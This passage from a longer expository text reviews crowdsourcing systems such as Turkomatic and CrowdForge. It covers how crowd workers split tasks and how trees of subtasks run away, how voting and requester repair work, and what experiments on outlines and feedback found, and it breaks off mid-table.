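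Later researchers have mostly remembered that workers lost sight of the goal. *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016) cites Turkomatic as evidence that workers need an expert to step in to divide work without derailing. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveys 107 papers on crowdsourcing workflows and chains of language-model calls. It mentions both problems, citing Turkomatic for poor worker-written subtasks that led to cascading errors and infinite loops.

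An infinite loop, called cycling, can start when a worker writes a subtask that repeats the task above it. Suppose a worker thinks "write the section on costs" is too much for 20 cents, and replaces it with "research the costs and write them up" and "check the spelling". The next worker faces almost the same job at the same price, and has the same reason to split it. The tree gets deeper and the requester pays for each new level, but the remaining work does not shrink.

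Starvation is the opposite problem, in which workers no longer take the HITs and the job stops. The essay on mistakes ended this way. One unfilled HIT can hold up the whole job, because the merge and any later serial subtasks have to wait for it.

Some starvation may have come from how workers searched for tasks on Mechanical Turk. Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues (2013), in *The Future of Crowd Work*, note that workers usually had to sort tasks by how many were available or how recently they were posted. A single Turkomatic HIT would rank low in a list sorted by number, and newer tasks would soon push it down a list sorted by date. Reposting it after five days put it back near the top of the newest tasks, but did not fix a low price or a confusing instruction. A HIT might therefore go unfilled because workers disliked it or because few saw it.

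### How a small change can make a tree run away

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from Turkomatic. Suppose workers split any task with probability *d*, always into *b* subtasks. Assume that *d* is the same at every level of the tree and that each decision is independent of the others. The task at the top then has *bd* subtasks on average, the next level has (*bd*)², and so on. Adding up the levels gives the expected number of tasks in the tree:

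```
1 + bd + (bd)^2 + (bd)^3 + ... = 1 / (1 − bd)
```

This formula holds when *bd* is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum grows without limit and the tree has no finite average size. With three subtasks to a split, the change is abrupt:

| Chance of splitting each task (b = 3) | Expected number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.33 | 100 |
| 0.4 | No finite average |

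If workers split 30% of tasks, the average tree has ten tasks, but if they split 40%, the average size is infinite. A requester would struggle to notice such a small difference before paying for the extra tasks.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. At 30%, seven jobs in ten are never split, and the others average 31 tasks. At 40%, about 82% of trees still end, usually because the first worker accepts the whole job. The other 18% keep growing for as long as someone pays. A requester could therefore see several small jobs succeed, even though the same process will eventually produce a tree that keeps growing.

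The number of subtasks matters as much as the chance of splitting. If workers always write two subtasks, the average size of the task tree stays finite as long as they split fewer than half of all tasks. With five, they have to split fewer than one in five, so a long plan is safe only if nearly all of its steps are small enough to do directly.

The least realistic assumption is that *d* stays the same. In a good decomposition, each subtask is easier than the task above it, so workers should become less likely to split tasks further down the tree. If *d* falls far enough, the splitting ends, even if workers split every task near the top. When tasks cycle, *d* does not fall, because the worker who gets the reworded task is deciding whether to split the same job again.

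The decisions are not independent either, since a vague request may lead workers to split too much throughout the tree. Every real tree also stops growing eventually, because the requester runs out of money or workers stop taking the HITs, so a tree that would have kept growing may be recorded as a case of starvation.

### Plans for oneself and instructions for strangers

Many of the faults in the decompositions would be harmless in a private to-do list. One worker's plan included the step "acquire a writing utensil or a computer". This is useless as a paid subtask because anyone who can accept the HIT already has a computer, and finding a pen produces nothing the next worker can use. At the prices used for the railway essay, pricing and solving this step would cost 25 cents, or 70 cents with three answers and a vote.

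That step was far too small, while others were too large and left the difficult part to the next worker. To choose the right size, a worker has to judge how much a stranger can do in one sitting for the fixed price. People rarely have to do this when they plan their own work, because they can write "do the research" on a list and decide later what it means.

Workers also wrote steps that only worked if the same person did all of them. Suppose a decomposition of the railway essay begins with "decide what you think about reopening the station", followed by "write down your reasons". If two people do these steps, the first may submit only "I have decided", and the second has to explain someone else's opinion. Marking the subtasks as serial does not help, because the second worker still doesn't know what the first one thinks. The first step has to require a written result, such as a one-sentence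 verdict and the facts behind it.

The best workers wrote self-contained instructions that a stranger could follow without guessing. For the railway essay, such an instruction might read, "Estimate the yearly cost of running trains to the reopened station, in about 100 words. Give your sources. Do not include the cost of repairing the track, which another worker is estimating." It specifies the task, the length, the form of the answer and what to leave out. Some untrained workers could evidently write like this, but Turkomatic needed good instructions at every split and had no dependable way to get them.

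Self-contained instructions can also become too long. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found reports that workers given long, complex instructions pay too much attention to the beginning or the end. They recommend giving each worker only the context they need. Someone dividing an essay into tasks therefore has to guess which details another worker will need and leave out the rest.

The workers' lack of skill may not explain all of these failures. Kim and colleagues point out that experts also find it difficult to break work into microtasks, and normally test and revise a workflow many times before it succeeds. Turkomatic's workers wrote a plan once, and other workers began carrying it out as soon as it was accepted, so an expert's first draft might also have failed.

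### The reward for a careful decomposition

Workers had little reason to write a good plan, because they earned the same whether they divided a task well or badly, and they had usually left by the time anyone used the plan. A poor plan caused problems for the requester and for later workers, who had to make sense of it.

Suppose dividing the railway essay pays 20 cents. A worker who spends six minutes thinking about overlaps and writing clear instructions earns $2 an hour, about the average rate that Kittur and colleagues give for Mechanical Turk. A worker who types "introduction, middle, conclusion" in one minute earns $12 an hour. Rejecting the second plan would remove the advantage, but in an unsupervised run no requester reads the plans to spot the bad ones.

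Fear of rejection can also cause problems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe workers who do too much, and damage the result, because they want their effort to be obvious. Kittur and colleagues mention "eager beavers", highly motivated workers whose well-meant contributions make things worse. When workers break down a task, the easiest way to show effort is to add steps, which can look conscientious even when each extra step gives another worker something pointless to do.

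Workers complained about Turkomatic's HITs on Turker Nation, a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. Such complaints may put off other workers, which would make starvation more likely. A worker who accepted a badly written subtask would naturally blame the requester, although another worker had written it.

Workers on the market often complained about bad instructions. Kittur and colleagues paid experienced workers in the United States and India $2 each to comment on the future of crowd work, and kept 100 of the 104 responses. "Too often the job itself is badly designed or is messed up", one worker wrote, adding that workers and the people who designed jobs misunderstood each other. Turkomatic had workers design the tasks themselves, but not all of them were good at writing clear instructions, despite their experience with unclear HITs.

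### Why verifiers and voters did not fix the plans

The single verifiers in the 2011 workshop version proved too weak a safeguard. Like the other workers, they were paid by the piece and had an incentive to finish quickly. They could approve a plausible plan in a few seconds, but to reject one they had to work out how a later worker might misread it, and they earned nothing extra for doing so.

Voting on several decompositions did not solve the problem either. Voters could choose whichever plan looked best at a glance, and they tended to prefer more detailed plans. Detail is useful when it tells the next worker what to produce. But a plan can also look detailed because it has many steps, and extra steps cost more and give the tree more chances to grow.

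An experiment on image descriptions shows how closely length and apparent quality can be related. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, compared two ways of getting workers to describe 30 photographs. In the parallel process, six workers each wrote a description without seeing anyone else's. In the iterative process, each worker could improve the best description so far. In both processes, workers voted between versions, and others rated the winning descriptions from 1 to 10.

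The iterative descriptions scored 7.9 on average and the parallel ones 7.4, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The iterative descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241. Length accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and the difference between the two processes disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

Preferring longer descriptions was reasonable in that experiment because the researchers had asked for factual descriptions, and a longer one can hold more facts. Length is a less reliable guide to the quality of a decomposition, since a good plan may have only two subtasks. A voter comparing a two-step plan with a ten-step plan may take the shorter one for lazy work, even if its two instructions are clear and eight of the ten steps in the other are unnecessary.

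The experiment also offers some evidence that voting helps. The winning descriptions from both processes scored slightly higher than their length predicted, and Little and colleagues suggest this may be because people had voted on them. Those voters could check the text against the photograph, whereas Turkomatic's voters had no similar way to check an untried plan.

There was also a good reason to ask several workers to plan independently. In another experiment, Little and colleagues asked workers to invent names for six fictional companies. Showing workers earlier suggestions raised the names' average rating slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4. But people working alone produced the highest-rated name for four of the six companies, and their best name scored 8.3, compared with 7.3 for the best name from workers who saw earlier suggestions. Separate attempts vary more, which helps when a requester needs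 only one good answer. The researchers could pick out the best name because they had paid for ten ratings of each, and people can judge a company name as soon as they read it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that workers are good at evaluating the overall structure of work and at quickly spotting outliers. This should help voters reject one ridiculous plan among three, but much less so when all three workers have written private to-do lists. CrowdForge later tried merging several workers' outlines instead of choosing one by vote.

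### The effect of many small errors

A job that needs many workers can fail even when each worker is fairly reliable. At the illustrative 90% success rate per step, the seven-task essay, which took nine steps, had only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of succeeding. This assumes that mistakes were independent, that any one of them spoiled the essay and that nobody corrected it later.

The actual success rate at each step may be lower than 90%. Kittur and colleagues cite estimates that at least 30% of submissions on Mechanical Turk could be of low quality. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, the chance of finishing the whole essay would drop to 4%. To finish nine essays out of ten, each step would have to succeed 98.8% of the time.

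Larger trees are even less likely to succeed. A tree of 55 tasks, split into threes, needs 73 steps. If each step has a 90% chance of going right, all of them would go right about once in 2,200 attempts. No requester could depend on such a process unless later workers could repair some of the errors.

The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. A worker merging two sections may correct a wrong date, and a weak paragraph does not ruin an essay. The calculation also does not account for errors clustering. If one misunderstanding causes all the bad steps in a job, more jobs will have none at the same average error rate, and more than 39% of essays will succeed.

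Errors in dividing a task are harder to repair. If a worker divides the essay without saying that it must reach a verdict, everyone else can follow their instructions correctly and the essay will still fail. Kittur and colleagues warn that errors grow as they pass through a crowd.

### No way back to an earlier plan

The loop also had no step for changing a decomposition after workers had accepted it. A worker estimating the cost of repairs might discover that the town had sold the track bed for housing, which would make the sections on passengers and running costs almost pointless. The worker could mention this in the answer but could not withdraw the other subtasks or ask for a new plan, so others would go on estimating passenger numbers for a line that nobody could build. Kittur and colleagues argue that crowds need ways to report problems and to stop and restart a process. In a later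 experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues let requesters repair the tree while it was running.

Kim and colleagues built revision into Mechanical Novel, a system for writing short stories on Mechanical Turk. Workers first drafted a story in six scenes. Five people each wrote a version of every scene, and others voted for the best. New workers then read the whole draft, said what they liked and disliked, and suggested a change beginning "What if". The suggestion with the most votes became the goal for the next revision. Ten workers voted on which scenes had to change to meet that goal, and any scene with at least four votes was opened for rewriting. The process could then be repeated with a new goal.

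In a controlled comparison, readers judged Mechanical Novel's stories to have stronger plots than stories from a workflow in which workers took turns improving the text. The researchers also gave workers in both systems six drafts with known narrative problems. Mechanical Novel's workers found and fixed problems with plot and character, while the others concentrated on spelling and grammar.

Unlike Turkomatic's voters, these workers could read a draft before deciding what was wrong with it. They also had less to decide, because the researchers had fixed the number of scenes and the sequence of steps, and no worker could split a scene into smaller jobs for other people. The experiment therefore supports letting a crowd revise its goals, but it did not test whether revision would have kept the road trip task from growing to 55 subtasks.

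## Turkomatic with requester repair and with experienced workers

In the unsupervised runs, the requester wrote a request and waited for the result. Turkomatic also let the requester follow and change the job through a diagram of the task tree, which updated as workers divided and solved tasks. The requester could rewrite a subtask, correct an answer or ask the crowd for a new one. Kulkarni and colleagues tried this kind of repair in a second set of runs, and gave the same requests to a small group of experienced workers.

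### How an edit spreads through the tree

A change to one task can make other work in the tree out of date. When a requester edited a task, Turkomatic discarded everything below it, since workers had written those subtasks to fit the old description. It also reissued any later tasks in the same serial sequence, because the people who did them had relied on earlier answers. It then had workers solve the parent tasks again, because the old solutions included material that no longer applied.

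Suppose workers have finished the essay on the railway station, and the requester notices that the cost section gives the price of an entirely new line. The town only wants to reopen the old one. The requester adds "using the existing track bed" to the description of the cost section, with these effects:

- Write a 600-word essay on whether the town should reopen its railway station: *plan kept, final merge done again*
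  - Describe the history of the line: *kept*
  - Estimate the cost of reopening the line: *edited and done again*
    - Estimate the cost of repairing the track and station: *discarded*
    - Estimate the yearly cost of running the trains: *discarded*
  - Estimate how many people would use the trains: *done again*
  - Use these findings to write a verdict: *done again*

The verdict has to change because it relied on the wrong cost. The passenger estimate may have been good, but it came after the cost section in a serial plan. The software had only the order of the tasks, so it could not determine whether the worker who estimated passenger numbers had used the cost figures.

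The price of a repair therefore depends on the edited task's position in the decomposition. The figures below use the same illustrative prices as before, at which the original essay cost $2.15 without redundancy. They hold if workers price every reissued task again and split the cost section in two, as they did the first time.

| Task edited after the essay is finished | Work done again | Cost of repair |
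|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | Everything | $2.15 |
| History | All four sections and the final merge | $1.90 |
| Cost of reopening | Cost, passengers, verdict and the final merge | $1.65 |
| Passengers | Passengers, verdict and the final merge | $0.70 |
| Verdict | Verdict and the final merge | $0.45 |

Correcting the cost section with three answers and a vote at each step would cost $4.80. It would also add 16 rounds of HITs, which would take a little over an hour if each round took the four minutes that Little and colleagues measured for one-cent tasks.

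The same correction would waste no work if the requester made it before anyone started the cost section. A requester who wants to save money should therefore read each decomposition as soon as workers have voted for it. But "estimate the cost of reopening the line" looks clear until a worker misreads it and does work that has to be discarded.

### Results of the second set of runs

Kulkarni and colleagues tested Turkomatic with three requests: a list of department chairs, an essay and a blog. In one condition, Mechanical Turk workers did the work while a requester monitored them. In the other, the workers were five experienced people from a graduate computer science course. The last column below gives outcomes for Mechanical Turk workers on their own, from a table the researchers published in 2011.

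| Request | Experienced workers | Mechanical Turk workers with a monitoring requester | Mechanical Turk workers alone (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department chairs | Finished without intervention | Finished after 3 interventions | Failed |
| Essay | Finished without intervention | Finished after 4 interventions | Failed |
| Blog | Finished after 1 intervention | Requester ended the job | Failed |

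The 2011 table also included the blog with requester intervention and listed it as a failure. The 2012 paper reports that the requester terminated the blog, which may refer to the same run. "Terminated by the requester" is more informative because it identifies who stopped the job, but it can sound like a choice to stop early. The run is a failure under either label, since the requester paid for work and got no blog.

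The blog was the hardest request for both groups. If workers have to set up a blog as well as write for it, whoever opens the account must pass the login details to the next person, and a mistake in doing so blocks all later work. An essay is only text, so any worker can continue where the last one stopped.

### Whether supervision made the difference

The evidence that workers can divide complex jobs as long as a requester monitors them is weak, although the table appears to support this conclusion.

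Kulkarni and colleagues seeded these runs, meaning they supplied the initial decomposition themselves. For the railway essay, this would mean giving workers the four sections and asking them to continue from there. A seeded run can show whether workers can carry out and extend a sensible plan, but the requester has already made the most important division.

The runs were also informal and very few. If supervision had no effect and two of the six Mechanical Turk runs in the table were going to succeed anyway, both would land in the supervised column by chance one time in five. The result for the experienced workers, three successes against three failures, would occur by chance one time in 20. These odds hold only if the runs differed solely in who took part, and the worker-only runs may have failed partly because of the older 2011 design, with its ten-minute rule and single verifier.

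The requesters had built Turkomatic themselves, so they knew how its task trees tended to go wrong and how each edit would affect the rest of the work. A first-time user might miss a subtask that was about to spoil the job, or rewrite a task near the top of the tree and discard hours of good work. The number of interventions also depends on the requester's standards, since a strict requester might have made eight changes to an essay that a more relaxed one would have accepted after two.

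The experienced workers don't settle the question either, because a requester was also available to help them and did so once, on the blog. Comparing them with the supervised Mechanical Turk workers mainly shows how much difference the workers made, and the two groups differed in several ways. The experienced workers were graduate students in computer science, who have practice breaking problems into parts and may have cared more about the result than strangers earning a few cents. They also knew the setting, so they were unlikely to mistake a department chair for a piece of furniture.

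Having only five workers could also have helped. A tree of seven tasks needs 16 paid answers without redundancy, or about three from each worker. Someone who has written one section of an essay knows what the essay is about when writing the next, whereas on Mechanical Turk the next section might go to a newcomer. One way to separate these explanations would be to run the same requests with five Mechanical Turk workers who stayed for the whole job, and with students who each did a single step.

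### Repair as information about what the requester wants

The interventions are more useful as examples of what the workers had been missing. In one case, the requester added an instruction not to copy from Wikipedia. People who assign essays for a living take this for granted, but a stranger can't tell from the word "essay" whether the requester wants original writing or just 600 words on a subject. A worker who pastes in an encyclopedia article may be cheating, or may think this is the quickest way to supply what the requester asked for. By adding the instruction, the requester told the next worker what was wrong with such an answer, which rejecting it would not have done.

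Only the requester had this information. Voters saw the same request as the other workers, so they could not have supplied it. They could choose the clearest of three answers, but if it was unclear from the request whether copying was acceptable, they had to guess too.

A requester who catches mistakes can also make a task much more likely to finish. At a 70% success rate per step, the railway essay had only a 4% chance of success. If a requester notices half of the bad steps and fixes them, the chance rises to 23%. If the requester notices nine in ten, it rises to 76%. These figures assume that every repair works and that mistakes are independent. An occasional glance at the tree would probably not be enough, because a requester who misses half of the mistakes still ends up with a bad essay about three times out of four.

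Such close attention takes a lot of the requester's time for a job whose HITs cost a few dollars. If the supervised essay had a tree of that size, four interventions would mean correcting nearly every other step. The requester would also have to keep checking the tree until workers finished it.

### Feedback in a controlled experiment

Two of Turkomatic's creators, Kulkarni and Hartmann, took part in a more careful test of whether feedback improves crowd work, described in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* by Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues. In May 2011, the team paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no feedback. Workers in a second group judged each of their own reviews against a checklist that included whether they had compared the product with others. For the third group, a member of the research team assessed the reviews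 using the same checklist, gave a score and could add comments. Workers in the second and third groups could then revise their reviews.

The assessor rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. Reviews averaged 5.69 from workers who had no feedback, 6.01 from workers with expert feedback, and 6.35 from workers who assessed themselves. Both kinds of feedback led to statistically significantly higher ratings than no feedback, but the difference between them was not significant. These scores are for the first versions of reviews written after feedback had begun, so they measure what workers carried over to reviewing the next product.

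The experiment therefore supports feedback but provides no evidence that a live supervisor is better than a good checklist. However, workers who received expert feedback revised their reviews more than twice as often as those who assessed themselves (56.5% against 24.8%), and revised versions scored somewhat higher than the originals (5.87 against 5.58). A checklist was less useful for judging quality, since workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

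Even the main result is uncertain. More than 200 people wrote reviews, but the analysis covers only 105 of them. In the self-assessment group, 78% of workers dropped out before completing all the reviews, compared with 61% of those with expert feedback and 47% of those with none. Careless workers may have left when they learned that someone would judge their work or that they would have to judge it themselves. Their leaving would raise the average even if nobody learned to write better, and Dow and colleagues could not separate this effect from learning. They also had other Mechanical Turk workers rate the reviews, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

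The expert assessor spent about 60 hours on the reviews. At the $10 to $15 an hour that freelance writers charged at the time, that would have cost $600 to $900, compared with about $220 for the 881 reviews that were not plagiarised. A checklist costs almost nothing to reuse. Workers dividing a task might use one to check that each subtask names the thing to hand in and that a stranger could do it without asking a question. Whether this would improve decompositions is an open question, because a product review is a job for one person and doesn't need dividing.

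Plagiarism was a problem here too, and the researchers excluded 25 of the 207 participants for copying reviews. The share excluded did not differ significantly between the groups. An instruction not to copy, like Turkomatic's, may help workers who had not realised that copying was wrong, but it will not necessarily stop the others.

### Better instructions for the same workers

Six years later, in *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues tested the effect of revising task instructions after a trial run. Seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks: sorting websites by their position on legalising marijuana, finding answers to search queries on web pages, and summarising a video. A few workers tried each task and commented on it, and the requesters then revised their designs. The researchers posted both versions on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned new workers to one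 or the other.

The requesters compared the results without knowing which version had produced them. They preferred the results of the revised task 51 times and those of the original 31 times. Random assignment meant neither version had better workers on the whole, so the improvement came from the task design. The Turkomatic runs lacked this kind of comparison, since the workers, the plan and the supervision could all differ between successes and failures.

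The effect was moderate, however, since the original task still won 38% of the comparisons. The same seven people also made all 82 judgements, so the result is less certain than it would be with 82 independent opinions. Clearer wording was only part of the improvement, because nearly half of the workers' comments were about the page itself, such as controls that did not work properly.

Gaikwad and colleagues argued that requesters often blame workers for failures caused by the requesters' own instructions. Their remedy could also apply to Turkomatic, where other workers wrote most of the instructions. A second worker could try a new subtask and report what was unclear before the rest of the crowd relied on it. Requesters normally test a task once and then use the improved version thousands of times, but a Turkomatic subtask might be used only once, so testing it could cost as much as doing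 it.

### Letting workers repair the plan

Kulkarni and colleagues proposed letting workers, too, use the editor to change the tree. A worker is often the first to find out that a plan will not work. With an editor, the worker who discovered that the town had sold the track bed could have removed the section on passenger numbers. But a worker who misunderstood the essay could just as easily remove a section it needs, and under Turkomatic's rules, one edit near the top of the tree would discard everything below it.

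*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) cites Turkomatic as an example of workers making inconsistent or illogical changes because they lacked context. The paper's own system, Foundry, still let anyone on a project copy the current plan, change its tasks, roles or teams, and submit the new version to the person one level above them. As a safeguard, the shared plan changed only after that person approved the new version. Programmers propose changes to shared code in much the same way.

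Three project leaders used Foundry to hire 93 freelancers and produce an app for ambulance crews, a card game and a website for planning workshops. All three projects met their goals within six weeks, and outside reviewers found the results acceptable. One marketing worker thought an overview of the app's features would be more useful than a page about hiring. Colleagues agreed, and the worker added the tasks needed to replace the page.

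The projects made 566 changes to their plans, but few came from ordinary workers.

| Project | Changes | From project leaders | From team leads | From other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Card game | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Workshop website | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |

These figures add up to a share of about 9% for ordinary workers and about 22% for leaders. Valentine and colleagues reverse the two percentages in their text, apparently by mistake. With the figures reversed, ordinary workers, who had no authority, appear to have changed the plan more than twice as often as the leaders. Ordinary workers made no changes on the ambulance app, the largest of the three projects.

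The freelancers were also much better placed to edit a plan than Turkomatic's workers. They had passed a skills test, typically earned $15 to $30 an hour and could discuss changes with colleagues in a chat channel. Half of their tasks took more than three hours. The three projects cost about $89,000 in total. No comparison group worked from a fixed plan, so the results don't show how much the editing contributed. On Mechanical Turk, a worker earning 20 cents would have had to study the whole tree, propose a change and wait for someone with enough context to approve it. Kulkarni later worked on MobileWorks, which paid some workers to manage others.

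## CrowdForge: worker-written outlines inside a fixed workflow

CrowdForge gave workers a smaller share of the planning than Turkomatic did. A worker could choose the sections of an article, but the requester had already decided that other workers would collect facts for each section and others would write them up. Aniket Kittur, Boris Smus, Susheel Khamkar and Robert Kraut built the system at Carnegie Mellon University and published it in 2011, the same year as the first version of Turkomatic. They also paid single workers to do the whole job for about the same money, so their results help show whether dividing it was worthwhile.

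### Partition, map and reduce

CrowdForge borrowed its terms from MapReduce but used people in place of computers. MapReduce is Google's method for splitting a large computation into pieces, processing them on many computers at the same time, and combining the results.

In *CrowdForge*, Smus defines each step by its number of inputs and outputs. A partition step splits one problem into several smaller ones, a map step turns one of those into one answer, and a reduce step combines several answers into one. At CastingWords, software could cut up the recordings and join the transcripts, so only the map step needed people. An unwritten article has no natural breaks for software to find, so CrowdForge had workers do the partition as well.

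The requester chose the order of the steps and wrote a template for each kind of HIT. The sample job in the setup instructions for the *CrowdForge* code has templates for creating an article, collecting a fact and writing a paragraph. The software checked Mechanical Turk every few minutes for new answers. When a worker submitted an outline, the software put each heading into the fact-collecting template and posted the resulting HITs, so the requester didn't need to know beforehand how many headings the outline would have.

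A stage ended when every HIT in it had been answered or had passed its deadline. If nobody took one of the fact-collecting HITs, the article could go ahead with the other facts, whereas a Turkomatic job could stall.

The prototype did not support recursion. A programmer could have workers divide each section into subsections, but had to write that second level into the workflow before the job began. Kittur's team hoped to let workers vote on whether a piece needed dividing again, a decision much like the one in Turkomatic's pricing step.

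### An article about New York City

For one article about New York City, a worker wrote an outline with seven headings: brief history, getting there, basic layout, neighbourhoods, getting around, attractions and ethnic diversity. Other workers each supplied a single fact about one heading, with the web address where they found it. Another worker turned the facts for each heading into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs in order. The 955-word article took 36 HITs and cost $3.15, or almost nine cents per HIT.

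One HIT for the outline and seven for the paragraphs leave 28 for the facts, an average of four per heading. An outline with *k* headings, and *f* facts for each, therefore needs this many HITs:

```
HITs = 1 + k(f + 1)
```

If the worker had written 12 headings instead of seven, the article would have needed 61 HITs and cost about $5.34. The requester would have paid more than expected, but the workflow would have added no further tasks, whereas workers in Turkomatic could have divided each of the extra parts again.

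The CrowdForge researchers separated fact-finding from writing because they thought researching and writing a whole paragraph was too much for one Mechanical Turk worker. They made this decision once, for every heading in every article, so they could not make an exception for a section that turned out to be unusually easy or hard. Turkomatic instead left such decisions to the pricing step.

Since the fact collectors worked separately, they could all have submitted the same fact. The facts about New York varied enough that repetition wasn't much of a problem. Showing workers what others had found might have prevented it, but the researchers pointed out that workers would also have had more to read and might have been drawn towards the same ideas.

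### Group-written articles and single authors

A requester could have hired a single writer for the price of the railway essay's task tree. CrowdForge's researchers compared articles written by groups with articles written by individuals. Groups of workers produced five articles about New York, which averaged 658 words and took an average of 36 HITs, at an average cost of $3.26. The researchers also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and these articles averaged 393 words, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Crowd Workers Are Not Online Shakespeares* (2011).

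Fifteen new workers rated each article from 1 to 5 on its facts, spelling and grammar, structure and general appeal. The group-written articles averaged 4.01 and the individually written ones 3.75, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). The Simple English Wikipedia entry on New York scored 3.95.

This is modest evidence that dividing the work improved it. The comparison covers only 13 articles, all about the same city, and the group-written ones were 67% longer on average. Raters may have rewarded the extra length, as they did in the photograph experiment by Little and colleagues, and the CrowdForge team did not report controlling for it. For a requester who wanted a longer article, groups were still cheaper, at about 0.5 cents per word compared with about 0.8 cents for single authors.

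The quality of the group-written articles also varied less (p = .03). One careless fact collector could spoil a sentence or two, but not the whole article, as a careless single author could. This consistency matters to a requester who has no time to read and reject bad work. Kittur told Carnegie Mellon University, however, that the aim was to show that crowds could do creative work, not to make articles cheaper.

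The outline was the weak point because a single worker wrote each one and nobody checked it before the software posted the next HITs. One of the five articles had a bad outline, and later workers had to find facts and write paragraphs for its headings. This spoiled the whole article, even though those workers might all have done their own tasks well. The groups still had the higher average, but the researchers wanted a way to stop one worker from doing so much damage.

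### Merging several outlines

Turkomatic's workers voted between competing decompositions and tended to favour the more detailed ones. The CrowdForge team tried having a worker combine several outlines into a new one. This can save a good heading from an otherwise poor outline, and a worker who sees three outlines side by side may notice what one lacks.

Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then made 20 random sets of three outlines and gave each set to a different worker to merge. These workers could use any heading from their three outlines but could not add new ones. Other workers compared merged outlines with originals and chose the one they thought would lead to a better article. Before choosing, they had to identify the matching headings, so that they had to read both outlines.

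They preferred the merged outline to the original 61% of the time (p < .001). Merging also seemed to remove the worst outlines. Seven of the 20 originals won 35% or less of their comparisons, but none of the merged outlines won less than 35%.

The researchers concluded that merging could work better than voting, but the experiment did not compare the two. It compared merged outlines with all the originals, whereas a vote would have picked one of the better originals. If everyone ranked the outlines the same way, the best of any three would beat a randomly chosen fourth 75% of the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Real voters disagree and make mistakes, so a vote would do less well, but it might still do better than 61%.

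The results for the best outlines are also hard to interpret. The top merged outline won 90% of its comparisons and the top original won 74%, but merged outlines competed only against originals, while originals competed against merged outlines, which were better on the whole.

The judges, like Turkomatic's voters, were also predicting how useful an outline would be, and nobody wrote the articles to check. A worker merging three lists could easily produce a longer one, and judges may have liked it for its length.

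Collecting three outlines and merging them would have added only three HITs to the New York article, or about 26 cents at the average price. A requester using Turkomatic, however, would have to pay for a similar step every time someone divided a task.

Headings are also unusually easy to merge, since a worker can delete duplicates and put the rest in order. It would be much harder to combine a plan that divides the railway essay into stages with one that divides it by topic. If all the subtasks went into one list, workers would research the same figures twice, so someone would have to design a new plan that used both divisions.

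Kittur later co-wrote *Crowdlines* (Luther, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), which compares ways of getting workers to build an outline from several online sources. It reports that a tournament, in which workers made outlines in parallel, was faster than having workers build on one outline in turn, and produced better and more varied outlines. This supports starting from several independent plans, as the oil-spill experiment did. Workers also did better with an interface that showed them more context and imposed less structure, so a stricter form does not always help people organise material.

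### A chart that no single worker would make

The researchers used two partitions to produce a chart comparing cars for an imaginary suburban family that drove two children to school and enjoyed occasional road trips. One worker listed what the family should look for, such as safety and reliability, and another listed cars they might buy. The software combined the lists into an empty table, with a row or column for every item. Workers then collected facts for each cell, and others condensed them into a sentence.

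The two workers could write their lists separately because criteria such as safety and reliability apply to every car. But the number of cells to fill was the number of cars times the number of criteria. Five cars and four criteria make 20 cells, while ten cars and eight criteria make 80, so the two workers could quadruple the cost even if each wrote a list of reasonable length.

The finished chart took 54 HITs and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get any worker to make a similar chart alone, although they offered more than the whole group had earned. This is stronger evidence for dividing the work than the New York articles, which individual workers were willing to write alone. But it only shows what people would accept on Mechanical Turk at that price, and a freelancer on a better-paid market might have taken the job.

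### A science story designed with journalists

The team then chose a job they expected to be too hard. With two professional journalists, Jim Giles and MacGregor Campbell, they tried to have workers turn a *Science* paper into a news story. The paper reported an experiment on how knowing what others liked affected which songs became popular.

A worker might not have the patience or expertise to read the whole paper, but one who read only part of it could miss the point. The researchers and journalists therefore started from the usual structure of a science story: an opening that gives the news, an account of what the scientists did and found, quotations from an author and an outside expert, and a discussion of what the findings mean. They designed a separate workflow for each part. Giles had also written questions for the experts that would suit almost any paper, according to *Testing the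 Limits of Crowdsourcing* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011). Workers would find the experts' addresses, software would email the questions, and other workers would choose quotations from the replies.

Even with this preparation, some of the first tasks failed. The researchers gave workers the paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for one HIT. After several attempts, they had workers read only the abstract. They also showed workers another paper's abstract and a news opening based on it, which made the request clearer than instructions alone had.

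Workers made one of the divisions in this project by picking out the passages that described each experiment. Other workers summarised the experiments one at a time, following a sample summary. As with the New York outlines, workers identified the parts, but the researchers had already decided what would be done with them.

The whole process had 31 subtasks, used 262 answers from workers and cost about $100. Four people rated 16 of the openings and eight of the research descriptions from 1 to 7. The raters were a journalist, the *Science* paper's first author, a graduate student in the field and one of CrowdForge's creators. The openings scored from 1.25 to 6.25 and the descriptions from 1.8 to 4.4. When ten workers had written openings, the journalist found that seven included the main finding. But none of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important result, that it was very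 hard to predict which songs would become popular. The *Science* paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

Workers could therefore produce usable material for an editor, who would still have to discard the bad openings and fill in what was missing. The $100 does not include the time the researchers and journalists spent designing and revising the tasks. Reusing the workflow would spread that work over many stories, and Giles's general questions were meant to allow this, but the team tested the workflow on only one paper.

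### Why the outlines worked better than Turkomatic's plans

Workers in both systems wrote decompositions, but CrowdForge's workers made far fewer of the decisions.

| Decision | CrowdForge's articles | Turkomatic |
|---|---|---|
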